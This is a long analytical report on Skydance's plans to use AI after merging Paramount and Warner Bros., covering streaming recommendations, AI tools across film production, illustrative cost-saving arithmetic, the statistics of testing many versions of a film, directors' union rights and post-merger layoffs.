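In the long run, the extra 9.1 million subscribers would bring in about $950 million a year. But if AI lowered the monthly rate only from 5% to 4.9%, the extra revenue in the first year would be about $47 million. Skydance's operating plan leaves out such gains and other extra revenue it hopes to get from the merger, according to 中金在线.

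So far, programmes appear to have helped Paramount+ more than personalisation has. The service had its best quarter ever for keeping subscribers between April and June 2026, when Pluto TV had barely begun to move to the shared platform. Executives credited that quarter's growth to the series *Dutton Ranch*, UFC fights and World Cup football. Higher prices also caused much of the revenue growth. Skydance reported that Paramount+ revenue rose 21% in the third quarter and average revenue per user rose about 14%.

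The bundle will make the effect of AI harder to identify, because subscribers who get two catalogues for one price have another reason to stay. Skydance could separate the two effects by showing new recommendations to a random half of its bundle subscribers, keeping the old ones for the other half, and comparing how many cancel. Ellison has promised to "iterate, test and learn", so the company may well run tests like this. Investors would see the results only if Skydance published them, and BNN Bloomberg's *Skydance details cost cuts, sets streaming bundle for early next year* (2026) reports that the company will stop giving quarterly subscriber numbers, as Netflix has done.

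## AI in film and television production

If AI cut Skydance's content bill of more than $30 billion a year by even 5%, the company would save $1.5 billion a year.

Ellison's argument is that AI will make budgets "more digestible", in a phrase quoted by Strange, so that studios can risk more original films.

*Jurassic Park* and *Terminator 2*, the films he named when he compared AI with computer graphics, are odd examples for someone who expects technology to make films cheaper. *Jurassic Park* cost about $63 million in 1993, and *Terminator 2* cost about $100 million in 1991, more than any film before it. Both were enormous hits because computer graphics let their directors show things nobody had been able to film convincingly.

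### What *The Terminator* cost

Ellison compared *The Terminator*'s $4 million budget with $60 million to $70 million today, but $4 million was only the film's first budget. The backers later raised it, and the film ultimately cost about $6.4 million, or about $20 million in today's money.

By Ellison's figures, the cost of making the film has risen at least fifteenfold. Based on the final budget and adjusted for inflation, it has risen by a factor of 3 to 3.5. That is still a large increase, and greater ambition can't explain it, because a shot-for-shot remake would contain the same scenes.

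Cameron filmed mostly at night on location in Los Angeles. His effects team used miniatures and stop-motion, in which animators move a model slightly between frames. A crew doing the same work today would earn more, since wages have risen somewhat faster than prices. The crew would probably also be larger, and the cast, insurance and producers' fees could cost more. AI could replace the miniatures and perhaps shorten the shoot, but it wouldn't lower a star's fee. Ellison did not break down his estimate, so it is unclear how much of the remaining $40 million to $50 million AI could save.

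*The Terminator* took $78 million at the box office without any of the technology Ellison was praising. His company, Skydance Media, later co-produced *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), which cost about $190 million and took $261 million worldwide. It reportedly lost its backers more than $100 million, despite its famous title and the involvement of both Cameron and Schwarzenegger. That experience gives Ellison good reason to want to risk less money on each film.

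### What AI tools do at each stage

Many image and video generators work by removing noise, or random speckle. In training, developers add noise to millions of pictures or clips, and the model learns to predict what to remove to recover the original. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written description or a reference picture. Video models process many frames together so that the movement looks continuous.

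Generated footage is a grid of coloured dots. A conventional computer-graphics scene also contains objects, lights and a virtual camera, which an artist can adjust separately. Many of the problems film-makers have with generated footage come from this difference. The crew of *Terminator 2* had to do most of the tasks that AI tools now perform, so the film is a useful guide to what the tools might replace.

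#### Storyboards and previsualisation

A storyboard is a set of drawings of planned shots. Previsualisation turns the plan into rough moving scenes, so the crew can work out camera positions and costs before filming. To plan the chases in *Terminator 2*, Cameron spent several hours a day for a week moving toy cars and trucks around. He filmed them and gave printed frames to the storyboard artists.

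A director can now describe a chase or upload a sketch and get a moving version within minutes. Mistakes matter less in previsualisation than anywhere else in production, because the audience never sees the result. If a car changes colour between shots, the crew can still learn something about the pace of the scene. But a generated shot may show a camera movement that is impossible in the real street, and the crew may not find out until the day of the shoot. Previsualisation built in 3D software avoids this problem because its virtual street is built to scale.

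This stage takes up a small part of most budgets, so cheaper drawings save little. Productions save more by finding out early that a scene doesn't work and not filming it. Cheap previews also make it possible to imagine producing many versions of one film.

#### Sets and backgrounds

In virtual production, actors perform in front of a wall of LED screens, and a computer shifts the picture as the camera moves. It is the modern form of a technique used for some driving scenes in *Terminator 2*, in which the crew projected moving scenery behind the actors and ran lights around a circular track to imitate a passing street. In November 2025, Paramount Skydance's leaders named virtual production alongside AI in their plans, according to TheWrap.

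Generative models can supply the pictures for the wall or extend a small set after filming. Some tools estimate the depth of each point in a photograph, build a rough 3D scene from it and generate whatever the photograph doesn't show. This works best for a distant skyline. If the camera travels too far, the generated parts may not line up, and a building may look different when the camera pans away and back.

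Resolution is another difficulty. A cinema 4K frame measures 4,096 by 2,160 pixels, or about 8.8 million, while a high-definition frame has 2.1 million. If a generator works in high definition, a second model has to generate the missing detail, which can flicker from frame to frame. Professional cameras also record many more brightness levels than ordinary online video contains. Artists rely on these levels when they brighten a shadow or match the colours of two shots, and a clip with only 256 levels per colour may show visible bands after such changes.

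#### Isolating and cleaning up images

To put a new background behind an actor, artists first have to separate the actor from the original background. Tracing the outline frame by frame is called rotoscoping, and a ten-second shot at the usual 24 frames per second has 240 frames. With an AI tool, the artist can select the actor in one frame, and the software finds the outline and tracks it through the rest. Loose hair, smoke and motion blur are harder and may still need work by hand.

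Cleaning up means removing things the audience shouldn't see. In *Terminator 2*, a rig and wires supported a motorcycle as it jumped into a concrete channel. The effects company Pacific Data Images had to hide about an eighth of each frame. It used software that filled in each wire by blending the picture on either side. This worked well against the sky but less well against trees, and artists corrected some frames by hand.

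AI tools do the same job by inpainting. The artist marks the unwanted area, and the model generates a replacement that fits the surrounding picture and the neighbouring frames. It can add a plausible branch where the older software could only blend colours. This is probably the most dependable way to save money with AI in production, because the work is repetitive and the surrounding footage limits what the model can get wrong. Many artists are paid to do this work, so the saving comes largely from paying them for fewer hours.

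#### Crowds and effects shots

A production can film 50 extras and use AI to generate thousands more behind them. The generated people are small and often blurred, so viewers rarely look closely at their faces. Fire, floods and falling buildings are harder to generate. Conventional effects software calculates how the water or rubble would move, while an AI generator imitates how such things looked in its training footage. The generator may produce a convincing collapse much faster, but it may also show debris passing through a wall.

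Directors ask for very specific changes, such as the same explosion half a second later and a little to the left. An artist working with a simulation makes that change by adjusting two settings, while an AI generator may return a different explosion. Artists can regain some control by guiding the model with a rough 3D animation or by generating smoke and fire as separate layers, but this brings back some of the work the tool was supposed to save.

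Keeping AI-generated shots consistent gets harder as a scene gets longer. Suppose each shot of a monster has a 90% chance of matching the others without correction. In a scene of 20 shots, the chance that they all match is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A building that collapses once is therefore much easier to generate than a character who appears throughout the film.

#### Dubbing

AI dubbing software transcribes the dialogue, translates it and produces speech in a voice that can resemble the original actor's. Some tools also alter the actor's mouth movements to match the new words. Translations often run longer than the original line, jokes may not translate, and even a voice that sounds right can lack expression.

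AI dubbing does little to reduce production budgets because dubbing happens after a film is finished, but it could help Skydance earn more from its library of more than 15,000 films. In a hypothetical example, an old film would bring in $20,000 in a small market. A conventional dub costing $50,000 would lose money, but if AI and a human editor could do it for $10,000, the film would be worth releasing there. The same reasoning applies to thousands of titles.

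### What Skydance has disclosed about its tools

Ellison did not name any of the AI tools he said Skydance was developing, or any film that had used them. GamesRadar+ said it was unclear how much Skydance's upcoming projects would use AI, if at all.

The clearest example of production technology is still the cloud system that Skydance Animation used on *Spellbound*, which is useful groundwork for AI but not a generative tool. Animation would be a sensible place for Skydance to start, because animators already have digital models of every character and set, and can use them to guide a generator with more consistency and control. The company now runs Skydance Animation in the same film group as Warner Bros. and Paramount Pictures, so a tool that worked at Skydance Animation could spread to the larger studios fairly easily.

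It is not known which AI companies supply Skydance, what its tools were trained on, how they affect a film's costs, or who would use them. Studios usually hire outside companies for much of their effects work, often at a fixed price. If one of those companies uses AI to finish a $10 million job for $7 million, it keeps the difference. The studio benefits only on later films, and only if competition forces the company to lower its bids. Skydance would get the savings sooner if it owned the tools, but it would also have to pay to develop them.

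### Results from other productions

Other studios have released more information, though most of it comes from executives with a stake in the technology. In July 2025 Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told investors that generative AI had been used to create a building collapse in *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series. The sequence was the first finished footage of its kind in a Netflix original. Sarandos said the team had completed it ten times faster than it could have with conventional effects tools, and that the series could not have afforded it otherwise.

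The speedup applies to only one sequence. If AI made a tenth of a series' effects work ten times faster, the total work would fall by only 9%. The remark about affordability implies that without AI, the producers would have had to drop the collapse or show less of it. AI improved the scene, but there is no sign that it made the series cheaper for Netflix.

Sarandos had compared costs more directly that April. *The Irishman* (2019) used expensive technology to make its actors look younger. Its cinematographer, Rodrigo Prieto, later directed *Pedro Páramo* (2024) and used AI tools for the same purpose. Sarandos said the whole of *Pedro Páramo* had cost about as much as the effects on *The Irishman*. That suggests a large saving, but *The Irishman* runs three and a half hours and shows younger versions of its stars for much of it, so the comparison can't give a price per minute.

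Barmack also mentions a deal between Google DeepMind and A24, an independent studio known for the kind of original film that Ellison wants to encourage. There are no known figures for the deal's cost or savings. A24 already had a cheap way of making effects. A core team of about five artists made most of the nearly 500 effects shots in the studio's 2022 film *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, before AI video tools were much use.

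#### Chinese films in 2026

Chinese companies have gone further and released whole films made with AI. In August 2026, two of them appeared on the streaming service iQiyi and earned back their production costs within a week, according to 新浪乐迷公社's *AI电影如何赚钱？* (2026). One was *灵魂摆渡·蝴蝶*, part of an established supernatural series. The two films also earned more than most live-action short dramas, which are cheap serials with very short episodes.

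This is the best commercial result so far, and it fits Ellison's theory that a low budget reduces the risk. But a film that costs very little can recover its budget with a small audience, and a Warner Bros. film has to do much more than outperform short dramas. 新浪乐迷公社 also reports a reaction against AI, with Google searches for "no-AI films" rising so fast in one month that they overtook searches for live-action films. Google's search engine is blocked in mainland China, so most of those searches probably came from people elsewhere, who are closer to Skydance's usual audience.

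AI-generated film has had a harder time in cinemas. *三星堆：未来往事*, a science-fiction film named after the Sanxingdui archaeological site, opened on 23 October 2026. 新浪娱乐's *AI电影来了，这会是一门好生意吗？* (2026) described it as the first fully AI-generated film to receive a Chinese cinema permit. Few people had bought tickets by the time it opened, according to 钛媒体's *首部AI院线电影票房遇冷，但字节、快手仍在冲击大银幕*. That article came out around midday on the day of release, so it relies mainly on advance sales. People may also have stayed away because they disliked the story or had never heard of the film. Still, the novelty of AI clearly didn't sell many tickets in advance. Woodbridge (2026), in a book based on a weekly newsletter about AI in creative work, writes that audiences already enforce a "slop ceiling".

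China Film, a large state-backed producer and distributor, is taking an approach closer to the one Ellison describes. At a results meeting in June 2026, it discussed AI tools for dubbing, previewing characters, designing scenes and helping directors develop ideas. *The Wandering Earth 3*, its science-fiction sequel, remains mainly live action, with motion capture, detailed 3D scans and virtual production.

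China Film has good reason to want cheaper films. Its revenue rose 5.65% in 2025 to 4.83 billion yuan, but costs rose faster, and its loss before exceptional items grew to 162 million yuan. The columnist 小谦笔记 (2026), in *AI进入片场之后，中国电影要讲一个更硬的资本故事*, argued that AI would be valuable to China Film if it reduced wasted and repeated work. The tools are too new for the 2025 accounts to show whether they reduce such work.

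### Did computer graphics make films cheaper?

Ellison expects AI to matter more than computer graphics did, so the history of computer graphics is a fair test of his argument about budgets. The technology was expensive at first. To create the liquid-metal villain of *Terminator 2*, the effects company Industrial Light & Magic expanded its computer-graphics team from six people to 35 and spent $3 million on equipment. Rendering, or calculating the final images, could take ten days for 15 seconds of footage. The villain's computer-generated shots cost about $5.5 million for only four or five minutes of screen time.

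There were 42 or 43 of those shots, so each cost about $130,000, or roughly $300,000 in 2025 prices. *Avengers: Endgame* (2019) had about 2,500 effects shots. At $300,000 each, they would have cost $750 million, far more than the entire film did. Many of its shots were simpler than those of a man made of liquid metal, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement, but the cost per shot has clearly fallen a lot.

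The cost of big films has not fallen. *Terminator 2* cost $94 million to $102 million, or $222 million to $241 million in 2025 prices. *Superman*, which Warner Bros. released in 2025, cost $225 million, according to Strange. That level of spending set a record in 1991 but was fairly normal for a superhero film by 2025. As effects became cheaper, film-makers used more of them. Other costs also rose, and effects had made up only about 15% to 18% of the budget of *Terminator 2*.

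Spending on effects is the number of shots times the average cost per shot. If AI makes each shot 30% cheaper, a director who asks for 43% more shots uses up the whole saving. Easier revisions also reduce the saving, because a director who can see another version tomorrow is more likely to ask for one.

Some film-makers have used computer graphics to make films cheaply. *Godzilla Minus One* (2023) had 610 effects shots by a team of 35 artists, reportedly cost less than $15 million and won the Academy Award for visual effects. Its director, Takashi Yamazaki, also supervised the effects, so he could approve or reject shots without sending them back and forth between companies. Lower wages in Japan also kept costs down. AI could make such films more common, but only if studios set low budgets and keep to them.

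### What cheaper effects could save Skydance

Take a film that costs $80 million and spends 25% of that on visual effects, and suppose AI saves 30% of the effects bill. All three figures are illustrative, since Skydance has not published its own:

$80 million × 0.25 × 0.30 = $6 million

If Skydance saved $6 million on each of the 30 films it has promised to release every year, the total would be $180 million a year. The table shows how that total changes with the other assumptions if every film still costs $80 million.

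| Share of budget spent on effects | AI saves 10% of effects costs | AI saves 30% | AI saves 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $24 million | $72 million | $120 million |
| 25% | $60 million | $180 million | $300 million |
| 40% | $96 million | $288 million | $480 million |

The cost of the AI tools would reduce these savings. Television could add to them. If 50 of Skydance's roughly 190 series each cost $40 million a season and spent 15% of that on effects, the same 30% saving would be worth $90 million a year. Together with the film savings, that would be $270 million a year, or about 0.9% of $30 billion in content spending.

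Faster production would also save some money outside the effects department. If shooting costs $250,000 a day and better planning removes five days, the studio saves $1.25 million. Finishing the film three months early would save another $1.4 million in interest if the studio had borrowed $80 million at 7%. These are again assumed figures, but they suggest that savings on filming could matter alongside cheaper effects.

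Choosing the right films matters more than saving money with AI. In its November letter to shareholders, Skydance said it expected Paramount's 2026 films to earn over $500 million more in lifetime profit than the previous year's. It also expected Warner Bros.' films to do badly in the fourth quarter, which would reduce adjusted EBITDA by $200 million, according to the summary by 中金在线. A few disappointing releases could therefore cost Skydance as much in three months as AI would save in a year in the $180 million example.

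### Would the savings pay for original films?

Cheaper effects help most on effects-heavy films, which are often sequels and superhero films. If AI cut effects bills by 30%, a $225 million film that spends 40% of its budget on effects would save $27 million. A $30 million drama that spends 5% would save $450,000 from the same cut. AI could therefore make the safest kinds of film more attractive relative to the original ones Ellison wants to encourage.

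Even on an original science-fiction film, a modest saving would not change the odds very much. Suppose a film like *The Terminator* costs $65 million to make and $35 million to market. If it succeeds, the studio receives $250 million in total, and if it fails, $20 million. The studio breaks even on average when:

chance of success = (total cost − $20 million) ÷ $230 million

| Production budget | Total cost with marketing | Loss if the film fails | Chance of success needed |
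|---|---|---|---|
| $65 million | $100 million | $80 million | 35% |
| $60 million, after a 30% saving on effects | $95 million | $75 million | 33% |
| $20 million, roughly the original film's cost today | $55 million | $35 million | 15% |

The second row assumes that effects are 25% of the budget. Even if the effects were free, the film would still cost about $49 million. To get near the last row, AI would have to reduce the cost of sets, crews, locations and shooting days, or the studio would have to accept a simpler film. If the cost fell that far, Ellison's argument would be much stronger, because the studio could approve films with less than half the chance of success it needed before.

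The films already on the schedule are weak evidence of whether Skydance would take those chances with cheaper AI production, because studios choose films years ahead. Seven of the nine cinema releases that Skydance named for 2027 in its letter continue or return to existing film series, including *Sonic the Hedgehog*, *A Quiet Place* and *The Lord of the Rings*. However, the company's original film *Heart of the Beast*, starring Brad Pitt, had taken more than $180 million worldwide by early November.

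Skydance has also committed to regulators that it will spend an extra $300 million a year on production in the United States, according to 中金在线. If AI saved $180 million on American films, the company might have to put that money into more American production to meet the commitment. That would support Ellison's case for making more films, but it would leave less cash for lenders.

### Why production savings are missing from the forecasts

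None of the four categories of savings covers production, and Ellison indicated that the forecasts leave out savings from AI in film production. Lang nevertheless begins by describing AI in film production as part of the plan to save $6 billion a year.

Leaving AI production savings out of Skydance's targets is prudent. The tools are at an early stage, directors may spend the savings on more ambitious scenes, and Skydance has published no before-and-after costs to base a forecast on. The omission also means investors can't hold Ellison to a savings figure. Skydance can still meet every target it has announced, including at least $10 billion of free cash flow in 2030, if AI saves nothing on production.

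Skydance may record the costs of its AI tools before the savings. It has to pay programmers and AI suppliers while it develops the tools, but a film that starts production with them in 2027 may not reach cinemas until 2028 or 2029. Most of the benefit to reported profit would come after the film's release, because studios spread a film's cost over that period in their accounts.

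## Testing many versions of a film

If AI let studios make films cheaply enough, a studio could make the same film several times and let audiences choose. Ellison raised this idea at a finance conference in March 2026, while talking with Gerry Cardinale of RedBird, who sits on his company's board. The event was probably FII Priority in Miami, where he also forecast $30 billion of content spending. He said that if a studio could "make the movie 15 times, 20 times, get that audience feedback", it would tell better stories. Barmack quotes the remark from a document on Paramount's investor site. Skydance declined to comment when Barmack asked about its AI plans.

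Ellison may have meant 20 versions side by side, or one film revised 20 times. Animation studios already do something like the repeated revision. Pixar screens a film internally as drawings with temporary voices and music, rebuilds it, and repeats this several times before finishing the animation. Barmack takes the remark to mean that many versions would be tested on audiences, and calls the end point "AI-as-tastemaker". That goes a little further than Ellison did, since in his remark the audience judges the versions and AI only makes them affordable.

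### What the 20 versions could be

The cheapest time to try alternatives is before filming. A studio could turn a script into a rough film with generated shots and synthetic voices, then change the ending or the order of scenes and generate it again. Current tools can do this, and studios have already considered a related use. In a passage of Lila Shapiro's feature for *New York* magazine that Longreads reproduces, an executive asks for a trailer made of scenes generated from the script, so that the studio can presell a film nobody has shot. Viewers of a rough version can tell whether they follow the plot or guess the twist too early, but not whether two actors who have not yet met will be convincing as a couple.

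Studios can also already make alternative edits after filming, with little need for AI. Editors have always been able to drop a subplot or move a scene, and software that searches every take for a line of dialogue makes the work faster. But editors are limited to the existing footage, so if nobody filmed a happy ending, the studio must shoot or generate one. A generated ending has to match the actors and sets in the rest of the film.

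The most literal version of Ellison's idea would be to generate 20 complete films. Landymore (2026), in *“Avengers” Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be a Fully AI-Generated Movie*, wrote in April that AI was nowhere near good enough to generate entire films. Feature-length AI films have since appeared, including the Chinese releases and *Hell Grind*. The company behind *Hell Grind* now gives away the prompts used to make such films, according to Patton (2026), *Higgsfield Academy Teaches How to Make AI Movies for Free*. The work still takes a lot of effort, according to the title of Seitz (2026), *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'*. Warner Bros. still can't use AI to produce 20 finished versions of a live-action film with well-known actors. For the films Skydance releases, Ellison's proposal works today as rough previews or re-edits.

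### Ordinary test screenings and "testing earlier"

Studios have tested films on audiences for about a century. In the 1920s the comedian Harold Lloyd previewed his films and reworked scenes that got too few laughs. Today a research company typically recruits a few hundred people who resemble the film's expected audience and shows them an unfinished cut, often with temporary music and effects. The viewers rate the film, say whether they would recommend it and list the scenes they liked least. About 20 may stay to discuss it. The film-makers then change the cut and may test it again.

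Such a test mostly finds problems. If half the audience doesn't understand why the villain spares the hero, the director can add a line, restore a scene or decide that the confusion is worth it. Testing 20 versions against each other also determines which solution is used.

In its November letter, Skydance listed "testing earlier" among the Paramount practices it is now applying to Warner Bros. films. It didn't specify what it tests, how early, or on how many people, and the passage doesn't mention AI. Skydance credits testing, tailored marketing and a stronger choice of films together for the improved profits it expects from Paramount's 2026 releases, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement is due to testing.

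### How the best of 20 versions can win by luck

Suppose a studio makes 20 versions of a film that are all equally good. It shows each one to 100 different people, who score it out of 100, and the average viewer would give any of them 70. Individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, so a typical viewer is some way above or below 70. Averaging 100 scores cancels out most of this variation. What remains is the standard error, the typical gap between the average of a sample and the average the whole audience would give:

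20 ÷ √100 = 2 points

For a single version, an error of 2 points does little harm. But a studio with 20 versions will look at the highest score, and the highest of 20 is usually one that got a generous crowd. If the errors follow the normal bell curve, the highest average will be about 1.87 standard errors above the true one:

1.87 × 2 ≈ 3.7 points

The winner would therefore score about 73.7, although it is no better than the others. Any one version has only a 5% chance of scoring 73.3 or more, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will. Revising one film 20 times and keeping the highest-scoring cut leads to the same error.

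If the studio retests the winner on 100 new people, its expected score is 70 again, because it won by happening to draw a generous audience. The studio should retest the original cut at the same time, in case the new audiences are kinder or harsher in general. It would also need more viewers, about 400 new ones for each of the two cuts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 4 points at the usual 5% significance level.

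In practice some versions will be better than others, so the contest does find improvements. The table shows how much of the winner's average lead is real and how much is luck, if the true quality of the versions also follows a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Winner's lead in the test | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 2 points | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
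| 4 points | 8.4 | 6.7 | 1.7 |

Twenty slightly different edits are therefore a poor use of 2,000 viewers. The studio is more likely to detect a difference between versions that vary more. It could also learn more by making each version a different combination of the same few changes. Two openings, two endings and five running times make 20 versions, and 1,000 people see each ending, so the standard error of the difference between the endings is only about 0.9 points. This works as long as the better ending is better with either opening and at any length.

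All these figures are correct only if viewers react independently, and people in the same cinema don't. Laughter can spread, and a broken air conditioner can annoy all 100 viewers. If just 5% of the variation in scores came from differences between screenings, the standard error would rise from 2 points to 4.9, and the winner's lead from luck alone would rise to about 9. Showing each version at several small screenings would reduce the problem.

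According to Fuster (2026), in *The Skydance Film Enigma*, Ellison has promised 30 films a year, rising to 32 from the third year. Testing 20 versions of each would take 60,000 to 64,000 viewers a year, any of whom could leak the plot, and retests would add more. Watching all 20 versions of a two-hour film would take a director 40 hours.

### From test scores to ticket sales

Even a reliable test score doesn't measure ticket sales. Recruiters invite test audiences, who watch for free, but the public has to choose the film over everything else that weekend. Most people who come on the first night have seen only the trailer, so a better ending can't attract them, though it can affect reviews and what they tell their friends.

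Suppose a film would take $100 million in cinemas, $40 million of it in the opening weekend, and that the winning version raises the remaining $60 million by 5%. Ticket sales rise by $3 million, and the studio keeps roughly half, or $1.5 million. If each of the 20 screenings costs $20,000, that leaves $1.1 million for 19 extra versions, or about $58,000 each. On these assumed figures, re-edits could easily pay for themselves, but new scenes with the original cast probably could not.

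Research on hits gives more reason for caution. In *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* (1999), the economists Arthur De Vany and David Walls studied about 2,000 films and found that a few huge hits dominated revenue. Results varied so widely that forecasts for individual films had almost no precision. The study compared different films, but versions of one film should vary less because they share a title, cast and marketing campaign.

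Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some people chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The researchers divided the rest into eight groups and showed them how often members of their own group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. One song that ranked 26th among people choosing alone came first in one group and 40th in another. Viewers at a test screening are like the people choosing alone, because they fill in their forms before they know whether the film is a hit. Test screenings may therefore be good at identifying a disaster but much less useful for choosing between two decent versions.

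Forecasters can make better predictions by combining viewers' reactions with other information. MOVIEMOD, a model that Jehoshua Eliashberg and colleagues published in 2000, used a three-hour session with consumers to forecast a film's box office before release, while also accounting for advertising, distribution and word of mouth. No known public study has tested many full versions of one film and then compared the scores with ticket sales, and studios usually keep their test results private.

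### Averages and taste

Barmack expects every union and director to oppose AI as a tastemaker. One reason is that an average score can favour a version nobody minds over one that some people love. Suppose 40 of 100 viewers give a strange, sad ending 95 points and the other 60 give it 50, for an average of 68. A conventional ending that everyone scores at 70 would win, even though the sad one has 40 admirers who may see the film twice and bring friends. A studio can partly correct for this by counting the people who would definitely recommend the film, as test screenings already do. But it would still be relying on what audiences like now, and some films take years to find their admirers.

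Studios have long changed films after test screenings, sometimes with great success. Paramount's *Fatal Attraction* (1987) originally ended with Glenn Close's character killing herself and her former lover facing arrest for her murder. Test audiences disliked it, so the studio paid for a new ending in which his wife shoots her. Close objected to the change, but the film grossed more than $300 million worldwide. *Blade Runner* (1982), which Warner Bros. distributed, confused preview audiences, so its backers added a narration and a hopeful ending. The film still did poorly, and Ridley Scott, the director, removed both additions from the version he released in 2007, which many critics prefer.

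Neither case is a controlled comparison, since cinemas did not show both versions to similar audiences at the same time. But both show that studios can use testing to overrule artists without AI. Ellison's proposal would make it easier to do this often. Changing the ending of *Fatal Attraction* took a new shoot, so the studio had to be fairly sure it wanted the change. If an alternative costs almost nothing, an executive has less reason to trust the director's first choice.

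Directors could oppose this without rejecting AI altogether. In November 2026 David Fincher outlined a way of using AI in film-making that is "still based on real human beings", according to Welch (2026) in *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking*.

### What directors' contracts allow

The Directors Guild of America (DGA), the union for US film and television directors, has negotiated detailed rights over editing. Its *Basic Agreement of 2020*, since renewed with changes, gives the director of a cinema film at least ten weeks after filming to prepare a first version, known as the director's cut, or at least six weeks if the film is low-budget. During that time nobody may interfere or edit the film behind the director's back. The ban includes editing "by electronic means", which presumably covers AI software, so a studio could not secretly produce 19 rival cuts while the director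 worked.

The director first shows the cut to the producer and to whoever has final cut, the power to decide which version the public sees. The studio must name that person in the director's deal memo. Some famous directors have final cut themselves, but usually an executive or producer has it. If a director asks for an audience to see their own version, the studio must preview it in public or show it privately to at least 100 people who are not its employees or their relatives.

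After the director's cut, the studio has much more freedom. It must still consult the director throughout the rest of the editing, offer the director the chance to shoot any extra scenes and give five days' notice of every preview, according to a DGA summary. A studio with final cut could meet these conditions and still test 20 edits and release the one the director liked least.

The rules are stricter when the studio wants to generate new material. Since 2023 it has had to consult the director before using generative AI in a film's creative elements. The four-year contract that members ratified in June 2026 also gives directors control over AI-generated footage, and studios must disclose their AI plans while negotiating to hire a director, as TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reported. The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), a guide for television directors,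 sums up the principle as "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer. If Skydance wanted a generated alternative ending, the film's director would therefore be in charge of making it, though whoever had final cut could presumably still decide whether to use it.

Most of these rights begin when the studio hires a director. Skydance might have more freedom if it generated and tested rough versions of a script before hiring one. It would have to tell candidates about the script, any existing footage it meant to use and its plans for AI, but the new director could inherit an ending that a test audience had already chosen.

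## Jobs, union contracts and copyright

Ellison said on the November call that AI "is a tool for artists and will never be a replacement for them", as Lang quoted him. Two weeks before the call, Skydance had begun offering staff money to leave, and on the day itself it confirmed layoffs in its games division. The company is not known to have attributed any departure to AI. But Ellison's assurance covers only artists, and most of the cuts he has announced are to offices and technology.

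### Buyouts and layoffs since the merger

Ellison made a broader promise to California lawmakers in March 2026, when he still needed approval for the merger. He said he would keep the two studios operating separately, "thereby preserving and potentially increasing jobs". Techdirt's *David Ellison Pretends He Won’t Fire Half Of Reeling Hollywood* (2026) quoted the promise and predicted mass layoffs to pay for the merger.

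At his first meeting with the combined staff, on 6 October, he said the companies were "not coming together to manage decline" (Manfredi, *Skydance CEOs Tease 'Aggressive' Content Investment, 'Difficult Decisions' to Come*, 2026). On 26 October the company offered some employees a one-time voluntary buyout (MyNewsLA, *Skydance Offers Some Employee Buyouts Following Warner Merger*, 2026). Dozens of people had begun leaving by early December, including journalists at CNN and CBS News.

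The first confirmed layoffs came on 9 November, when Skydance Games dismissed at least 25 people. A spokesperson said the division was reorganising and had decided to "scale down some of our projects" (Manfredi, 2026, *Skydance Games Cuts Staff Amid Reorg One Month After Warner Bros. Merger*).

Much larger cuts may follow. On 3 December the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Skydance could eliminate up to 8,000 jobs, roughly half of Warner Bros.' US and Canadian workforce. The number came from one unnamed source, who said Skydance had signalled it to investors (Lang, 2026, *Skydance Could Cut Half Of Warner Bros. Jobs*). Skydance replied that it had never disclosed a labour target or discussed one with investors, so any reported number was wrong (Aurum, 2026, *Warner Bros Layoffs Could Hit 8,000 as Skydance Hunts $6B*). It gave no number of its own. Warner Bros. staff described the mood as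 "grim" to Goldberg (2026, *Warner Bros. Mood Glum Amid Skydance Layoff Chatter*).

The 8,000 figure is compatible with the savings plan. Assuming each job costs the company $175,000 a year in pay and benefits, cutting 8,000 jobs would save $1.4 billion a year, just under a quarter of the $6 billion target. Skydance could also reach the target with fewer layoffs and larger savings on buildings and suppliers.

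News reports often mention a second figure, about 4,500, which comes from the consultancy CVL Economics. Before the merger closed, the firm estimated that it put 4,495 job-years of film and television work at risk in Los Angeles County. A job-year is one full-time job lasting one year. The estimate covers three years, according to MyNewsLA's *Over 4K LA Film, TV Jobs at Risk in Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger* (2026), so if the losses were spread evenly, there would be about 1,500 fewer jobs at any one time. EconoTimes' *Skydance Targets $6 Billion in Synergies as Merger Job Risks Emerge* (2026) points out that the estimate is not a layoff forecast.

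Anyone who loses a job in Los Angeles will face a weak job market. The local entertainment industry has lost an estimated 57,000 jobs in four years, according to MyNewsLA's *Skydance Plans Broad Layoffs* (2026). The September settlement with California's attorney general commits the company to its 30 films a year for five years and to keeping both studio lots. The reported terms do not include a minimum number of jobs.

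### Duplicate jobs and automated jobs

Skydance will merge its two largest television studios in January 2027 and will then need one head of finance for them instead of two. The merger eliminates that job whether or not Skydance uses AI. Automation would be the cause if Skydance later had AI check production contracts and employed fewer lawyers.

The departures so far look like the result of reorganisation. The buyouts began less than three weeks after the merger closed, which left little time to introduce new AI tools across both companies. The company attributed the departures in games to having less work to do. It had also combined the Warner Bros. and Paramount games businesses, so some jobs may have been duplicates.

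Later job cuts will be harder to attribute to either consolidation or AI alone. In November Skydance put Nickelodeon, Cartoon Network, Adult Swim and Warner Bros.' television animation studios under one executive, Michael Ouweleen. If those studios also adopt AI tools next year, a single round of layoffs could have both causes.

New York State's layoff filings may provide some evidence of whether AI contributed to job cuts. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers reporting mass layoffs whether automation, including AI, was a reason. CBS and HBO both have large offices in New York, so Skydance should have to answer if it makes big layoffs there. But employers report their own reasons, and Skydance could truthfully cite the merger even if AI had allowed it to cut more jobs.

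Some lost work would never appear on a form like this. Many film crews and effects artists move from project to project, so AI could reduce their income through shorter contracts or fewer offers, without anyone being laid off.

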